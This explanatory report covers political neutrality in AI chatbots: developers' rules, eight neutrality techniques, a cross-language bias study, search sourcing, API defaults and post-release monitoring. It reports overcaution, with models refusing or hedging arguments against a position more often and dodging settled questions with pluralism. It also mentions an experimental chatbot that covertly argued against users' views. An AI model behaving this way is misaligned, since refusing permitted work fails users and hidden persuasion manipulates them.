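Suppose a user writes, "Now that violent crime is at a record high, which candidate will be toughest on it?" The US violent crime rate is about half what it was in 1991, so an accurate answer has to correct the premise. But Anthropic has trained Claude on a character trait under which it isn't Claude's place "to push humans to challenge their perspectives". The trait also includes presenting objective data, so the best reading is that Claude should give the figure and then compare the candidates, without lecturing the user about their fear of crime. A model trained on many examples of the trait might instead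 learn to leave false premises uncorrected. Askell and Carlsmith mention this kind of risk when they note that training Claude on even narrow behaviour often has broad effects.

Under another trait, Claude should answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. This works for a question about the right level of taxation. But on climate change, many readers will take an accurate answer as a sign of liberal politics, and a model could avoid that only by being vague about the evidence.

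The rules on language can also conflict. A user who asks for the best case against abortion expects to read about "unborn children", and a version that used only the word "fetus" would not sound like the work of an opponent of abortion. The sensible solution is for a model to use neutral terms when it speaks for itself and a side's own terms when it argues for that side. Persuasion is harder to settle. Anthropic has trained Claude not to produce rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views" or serve as a political advertisement, but a very good speech for a carbon tax could do both. The rule depends heavily on the word "unduly", which it doesn't define.

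OpenAI's rules leave a similar gap. The new Model Spec has a section on using context, including past conversations and memories, to understand what a person wants. Mowshowitz summarises the advice as adjusting to what the model knows about the user without overgeneralising or overriding the details of the request. If a model remembers that a user supports gun rights, it could reasonably use that to choose examples, but less reasonably to choose a conclusion. Mowshowitz mainly criticises the update because many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

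### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Rules like these apply to single answers. Fisher and colleagues think full neutrality is impossible, but they list eight techniques for approximating it, some of which apply to a whole system or the whole market.

In an invented example, a renter asks, "Who should I vote for as governor if I want lower rents?" One candidate, Reyes, would limit how much landlords can raise rents. The other, Holt, would relax planning rules so that developers can build more homes.

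| Level | Technique | Definition in words | What the voter gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The answer has no content. | A statement that the model can't help |
| Answer | Avoidance | The answer's meaning is further from that of a direct answer than a chosen threshold. | The date of the election and an explanation of what a governor does |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | The answer consists of every reasonable view. | The case for Reyes, the case for Holt, and the case that neither plan would help much |
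| Answer | Output transparency | A biased answer comes with a description of its bias. | A recommendation of Reyes, with a note that it favours regulation |
| System | Uniform neutrality | The answer stays about the same when information about the user or the political topic changes. | The same answer that a landlord or a supporter of the other party would get |
| System | Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a model whose bias matches their own. | Reyes if the voter leans left, Holt if the voter leans right |
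| System | System transparency | A biased model comes with a description of its bias. | Whatever the model says, and a published account of its leanings |
| Market | Neutrality through diversity | Different models' answers to the same question vary by more than a chosen threshold. | Different advice from different chatbots |

Fisher and colleagues used their own judgment, rather than measurements, to decide whether each technique has five qualities: usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness to all viewpoints, and user agency (the user's control over what information they get). They concluded that uniform neutrality has all of these except user agency, and that each of the other techniques has three.

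Refusal is safe and easy to understand, but it frustrates users and can keep them from information they need, such as their rights. Avoidance gives users a little more information but is less clear, because they may not realise that the model has dodged the question. Reasonable pluralism gives the most complete answer, but its answers are long and risk false balance, and someone has to decide which views are reasonable.

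The two forms of transparency disclose a bias and leave the user in control, but they don't remove the bias. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which people who knew a model was biased were still influenced by it. Reflective neutrality gives people what they want but reinforces what they already believe, and it is hard to distinguish from sycophancy. Diversity has the same merits and risks as a market of openly partisan models. Contradictory answers may also confuse people, who need to know which way each model leans.

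The formal definitions are looser than the ideas behind them. A soup recipe would count as avoidance, because its meaning is far from a recommendation of either candidate. A model that told every user to vote for Reyes would meet the definition of uniform neutrality towards users. A market in which all the models leaned left, some slightly and some extremely, could pass the diversity test, because variance measures how spread out the answers are, not whether they balance. A developer that reports meeting one of these definitions has therefore shown fairly little unless it also reports what the answers contained.

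Combining techniques would work better for the renter's question than using any one alone. The model can say that, on the evidence, limits on rent increases tend to help sitting tenants but can reduce the supply of rented homes, while new building tends to lower rents slowly. It can then give the case for each candidate and leave the choice to the voter. Uniform neutrality would require it to give the same substance to anyone who asked the same question, but it could still concentrate on rents because the question is about them.

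A company also needs a way to decide which technique suits which question. Fisher and colleagues give an example of a decision tree based on whether the user wants information or an opinion, whether the prompt forces a viewpoint, whether people really debate the matter, and whether a balanced overview is feasible. An overview is feasible for two candidates for governor but not for "Who is the best president?", where the tree falls back on partial information or avoidance. For disputed facts and conspiracy theories, the choice also depends on whether the user is writing in good faith. Judging this is risky, because a model that rated one side's wording as more sincere would treat the two sides differently before answering. The alternative is to choose the technique based on which answers users prefer. This handles unusual questions better but can favour the majority.

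Fisher and colleagues also tested which techniques models were already using. GPT-4o gave pluralistic answers to 99.3% of questions about political opinions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same for 68.8% of questions based on the UN Declaration of Human Rights, where the researchers thought a direct answer was right. The models are now old, and the labels came from a grader model that matched human judgments only 75% of the time. Still, the result illustrates how a technique that suits contested questions can spread to questions that most people regard as closed.

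To make system transparency practical, the paper proposes a "political nutrition label". The label would show where a model stands on several scales, such as economic and social issues, and list likely sources of bias, including the training data and the make-up of the teams that rated answers. If a government chose the scales, it could require a label that favoured models supportive of its leader. Civil society groups would be more independent but could not compel companies to take part. The paper calls for separate labels for different countries and languages, though more recent evidence suggests that even these would be too coarse.

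### How the language of the question changes the answer

A company that tests its model once, in English, learns little about what other users see. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its even-handedness test focused on American politics, assessed single replies to short prompts, and weighted every topic equally, regardless of how much the public cared about it.

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, November 2026) measured how much the language matters. It tested 11 models from nine developers in five countries, in 16 languages and on 14 topics, including democracy, immigration, healthcare and public transport. For each of the 2,464 combinations of model, language and topic, the model wrote 10 passages in favour of a position, 10 against it and 10 in response to neutral requests, for a total of about 74,000 passages.

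To compare languages fairly, the team measured each model against its own arguments:

1. Software called an embedding model turned every passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. For each cell, the team trained a simple classifier to tell that cell's passages in favour from its passages against.
3. The classifier then scored the cell's neutral passages from −1 (like the case against) to +1 (like the case in favour).
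4. The team repeated this with three embedding models, put the scores on a common scale and averaged them. The average for a cell is its "neutral point".

A neutral point shows whether a supposedly neutral text about, for example, immigration reads more like the model's own case for immigration or its case against it, written in the same language. It doesn't show whether the model leans left or right.

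| Source of variation | Share of total variance |
|---|---|
| Differences within a cell | 88.0% |
| Language in combination with topic | 6.4% |
| Topic alone | 3.1% |
| Language alone | 1.0% |
| Model, alone or in any combination | 1.4% |

The last four rows are the systematic part, about 12% of the total. The shares for language and model are:

language = (1.01 + 6.42) / 11.98 = 62%

model = (0.04 + 0.26 + 0.06 + 1.07) / 11.98 = 12%

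The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variance as the choice of model. If anything, this understates the effect of language, because the calculation attributes variance from particular combinations of model and language to the model. The models also shared much of the pattern, so switching to a competitor's model would not remove the problem. The average of ten models predicted the eleventh model's pattern with a mean correlation of 0.61, or about 0.9 after correcting for sampling noise.

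The 88% within cells means that passages from the same model, in the same language and on the same topic, varied far more than the cell averages did. Each neutral passage in a cell came from a differently worded prompt. When the team removed the randomness from five models' output, the share within cells fell only from 87.3% to 86.8%. Wording clearly matters, but wording effects that the models had in common account for at most 45% of the variation within cells. The rest, which Amayuelas and colleagues also attribute to wording, could be individual models' reactions to particular prompts or measurement error. Either way, a developer can learn very little about a model's position from one answer to one prompt. Even ten answers per cell gave a reliable picture only when the team averaged over models.

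### Why a fixed correction per language would not work

The study found almost no tendency for a model to lean the same way on every topic in a given language, so a developer could not correct its Japanese answers, for example, by shifting them all by the same amount. The table gives some of the neutral points, averaged over the 11 models. Each figure is the difference between a language's neutral point and the average for all 16 languages on that topic.

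| Topic | English | Japanese | Portuguese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | +0.52 | −0.96 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Healthcare | −0.70 | +0.22 | +0.01 | −0.08 |
| Public transport | −0.23 | +0.18 | −0.42 | +0.81 |
| Military | +0.16 | −0.48 | +0.11 | −0.45 |
| AI regulation | +0.01 | +0.49 | +0.17 | +0.14 |
| Average of all 14 topics | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.03 | +0.14 |

The average for Japanese is −0.05, so a fixed correction would add 0.05 to every topic. Democracy would move from −0.96 to −0.91, and AI regulation would move further from the centre, from +0.49 to +0.54. The correction would be negligible where the gap is large and would have the wrong sign on more than half of the topics. The difference between Chinese and Portuguese also depends on the topic. Neutral texts about public transport were much closer to the case in favour in Chinese than in Portuguese, but those about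 the military were closer to it in Portuguese.

A correction would have to be specific to each language and topic, which means 224 corrections for this study alone. Even those might fail, because the answers vary so much with wording. Training a model to give consistent answers across languages looks more promising, but Amayuelas and colleagues did not try it.

Some of the differences may come from the translations. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the short phrases used to build the prompts, and each language had only one version. To estimate the effect, the researchers compared prompts that used near-synonyms, such as "about" and "regarding". Changing the synonym moved the neutral point by 0.163, changing the language by 0.284, and changing the model by 0.085. Translation could explain a fair part of the language effect, but probably not all of it. Three human raters, who covered four of the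 languages, agreed only moderately with the classifier on single passages but much more closely on topic averages.

Some differences between languages are reasonable, since a text about healthcare in Portuguese may discuss different institutions from one in English. The team compared the differences with people's values in the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and found no link on any of the 11 topics it could check, although 16 languages are too few to rule one out. If the differences don't follow what speakers of a language think, they are harder to defend as respect for local opinion.

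### The topics on which every model did worst

In the same study, a grader model compared 12,318 pairs of passages for and against a position, using instructions based on Anthropic's test. It rated 14.5% of the pairs uneven. All 11 models did worse on gender, immigration and climate change than on the other topics. On those three, 60% to 75% of pairs were even-handed, compared with more than 82% on every other topic. When the help was uneven, the models gave better help to the side in favour 11.5 times as often as to the side against. In all 16 languages, they also put more caveats into arguments against a position. They refused to write these arguments almost three times as often as arguments in favour.

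The prompts may explain part of this. The team inserted a topic and a point of view into sentence templates, and some of the resulting prompts are not fair opposites. One template produces "Prepare a report opposing gender equality", which is a much more extreme request than a report in favour of it. For climate change, the same template produces "Prepare a report supporting climate change", which hardly makes sense. Immigration doesn't have this problem, so its result is probably the most reliable of the three.

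The overall rate of even-handedness also depends on the grader. On a smaller set of pairs, the chosen grader, Gemini 3 Flash, rated 85.9% as even-handed, while GPT-5.4 mini rated 97.2% as even-handed. But the graders agreed on which topics were worst and which side got more help. A company that sells its chatbot worldwide should at least test those three topics separately in each language, because an average over all topics would hide them.

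### Web search and the choice of sources

Amayuelas and colleagues tested what models write from training alone. Web search adds several places where a slant can enter. The product turns the user's question into a search query, a search engine ranks the results, and the model selects which pages to read, rely on and cite.

For the renter's question, a search for "rent control problems" will find different pages from one for "rent control benefits". Even a neutral query may return mostly one campaign's pages if that campaign has published far more about housing than the other. The model might then summarise the pages it finds fairly and still give a one-sided answer. Some partisan groups also run sites that look like local newspapers, and citing one can make a campaign message look like reporting.

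When a user asks about candidates' housing policies, the model should answer the factual part of the question from housing statistics and research, whichever candidate the evidence favours. For the candidates' plans, the best sources are their own published proposals. Citing equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning sites would not make the answer neutral. When the model relies on an advocacy group, it should say who runs the group, so that the user can allow for its interests.

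A company can find out whether a slanted answer comes from the model or from its sources by asking the same question with search off, with live search, and with a fixed set of pages that people from both sides have approved. If the slant appears only with live search, the company needs to change the search and not the model. Retraining the model to lean the other way would make it overcorrect on questions that don't need a search.

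### The app and the developer interface

Companies offer the same model in two main forms. Consumers use an app, where the maker adds a system prompt and often memory and search. Businesses connect their own software to the model through a developer interface (API) and write their own instructions.

A company's rules on politics may apply to its app but not to its API. The behaviours Anthropic listed in 2025 are for its own platforms. According to a footnote, API users don't have to follow them and can configure Claude to reflect their own values, within the company's usage policy. The system prompt for Anthropic's app contains the even-handedness instructions. In tests by Phan and colleagues, these instructions made Claude's framing more consistent but its answers less helpful. A business that uses the API gets neither effect unless it writes similar instructions.

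Most researchers test models through the API, because it lets them send thousands of prompts automatically. Amayuelas and colleagues did too, so their findings describe what a business starts with more closely than what a consumer sees. Likewise, a bank or a school can't tell from a good score for the app how the model will behave in its own product. A company should publish results for both the app and the API, and state which system prompt, search setting and memory setting it used.

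### Who may change the default

OpenAI and Anthropic both treat balance as a default that others can change. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. Some of OpenAI's rules are at "user level", meaning a user can explicitly override them. The rule about an objective point of view was one of these in the earlier version of the Model Spec. Askell and Carlsmith say that businesses may want to change Claude's political defaults and that Claude should generally comply.

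There are good reasons to let both users and businesses make a chatbot politically one-sided. A student preparing for a debate needs one side's arguments, and a trade union or a conservative magazine may want an assistant that shares its outlook. But while the student knows what they asked for, a customer may not know that a business has told its chatbot to favour one party. The customer may then attribute its answers to the model's supposed objectivity.

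A reasonable rule would let users freely change a model's point of view in their own conversations, and let businesses change it if they tell their customers. Neither should be able to change the facts it states. OpenAI already promises this for its personalisation settings. Disclosure would satisfy the exception in the US order on federal purchasing and would probably address the concern behind the FTC's proposal.

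Askell and Carlsmith offer a test that could mark the outer limit. It is a warning sign of manipulation if Claude is trying to influence someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, or that the person would be upset to discover. A party's chatbot that argues openly for the party would pass. The chatbot that Velez and colleagues built for their experiment, which argued against users' views without telling them, would fail if a business used it on its customers. But the test depends on the model recognising the situation, and a business could split a hidden campaign into instructions that each look harmless.

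### Monitoring after release

Tests before release use invented questions. To see what people ask in practice, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations with Claude from a single week. In the United States, 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. About 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. More often, people asked questions that could help them decide for themselves, such as where a candidate stood on an issue.

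A company should use these shares to decide what to test, since a test made up only of requests for voting advice would cover about one in 575 of the political conversations. Random sampling is also a poor way to study the most sensitive requests because they are so rare. At a rate of 0.01%, a sample of 250,000 conversations contains about 25 of them, too few to tell whether Democrats and Republicans get equally fair answers. To find 1,000, a company would have to search about 10 million conversations. It would need to pick out election questions deliberately, using automated tools that hide users' identities from reviewers, because people's political questions can reveal their views.

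The company has to compare the answers different users receive, because an answer can look balanced on its own. It should take real questions, remove personal details and send them again with one thing changed at a time: the party of the candidate, the apparent politics of the user, the wording, the language, or whether memory and search are on. The Princeton audit of ChatGPT's memory used this method on real accounts. For each version, the company would record the arguments, factual errors, refusals and sources cited. It would also need ratings from people on both sides rather than a count of complaints.

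The checks have to continue for as long as the product is in use. A new model, an edited system prompt, a different search supplier or a change in the news can each change political answers without anyone intending it. OpenAI has held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum, and such sessions can reveal problems that the tests were not designed to find. Businesses that write their own instructions would also have to run their own checks, because the model's maker has tested a different product.

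A company should also decide in advance how large a difference calls for a correction, and publish that threshold. Otherwise it will be tempted to act on the differences that cause a public row and to explain away the rest.
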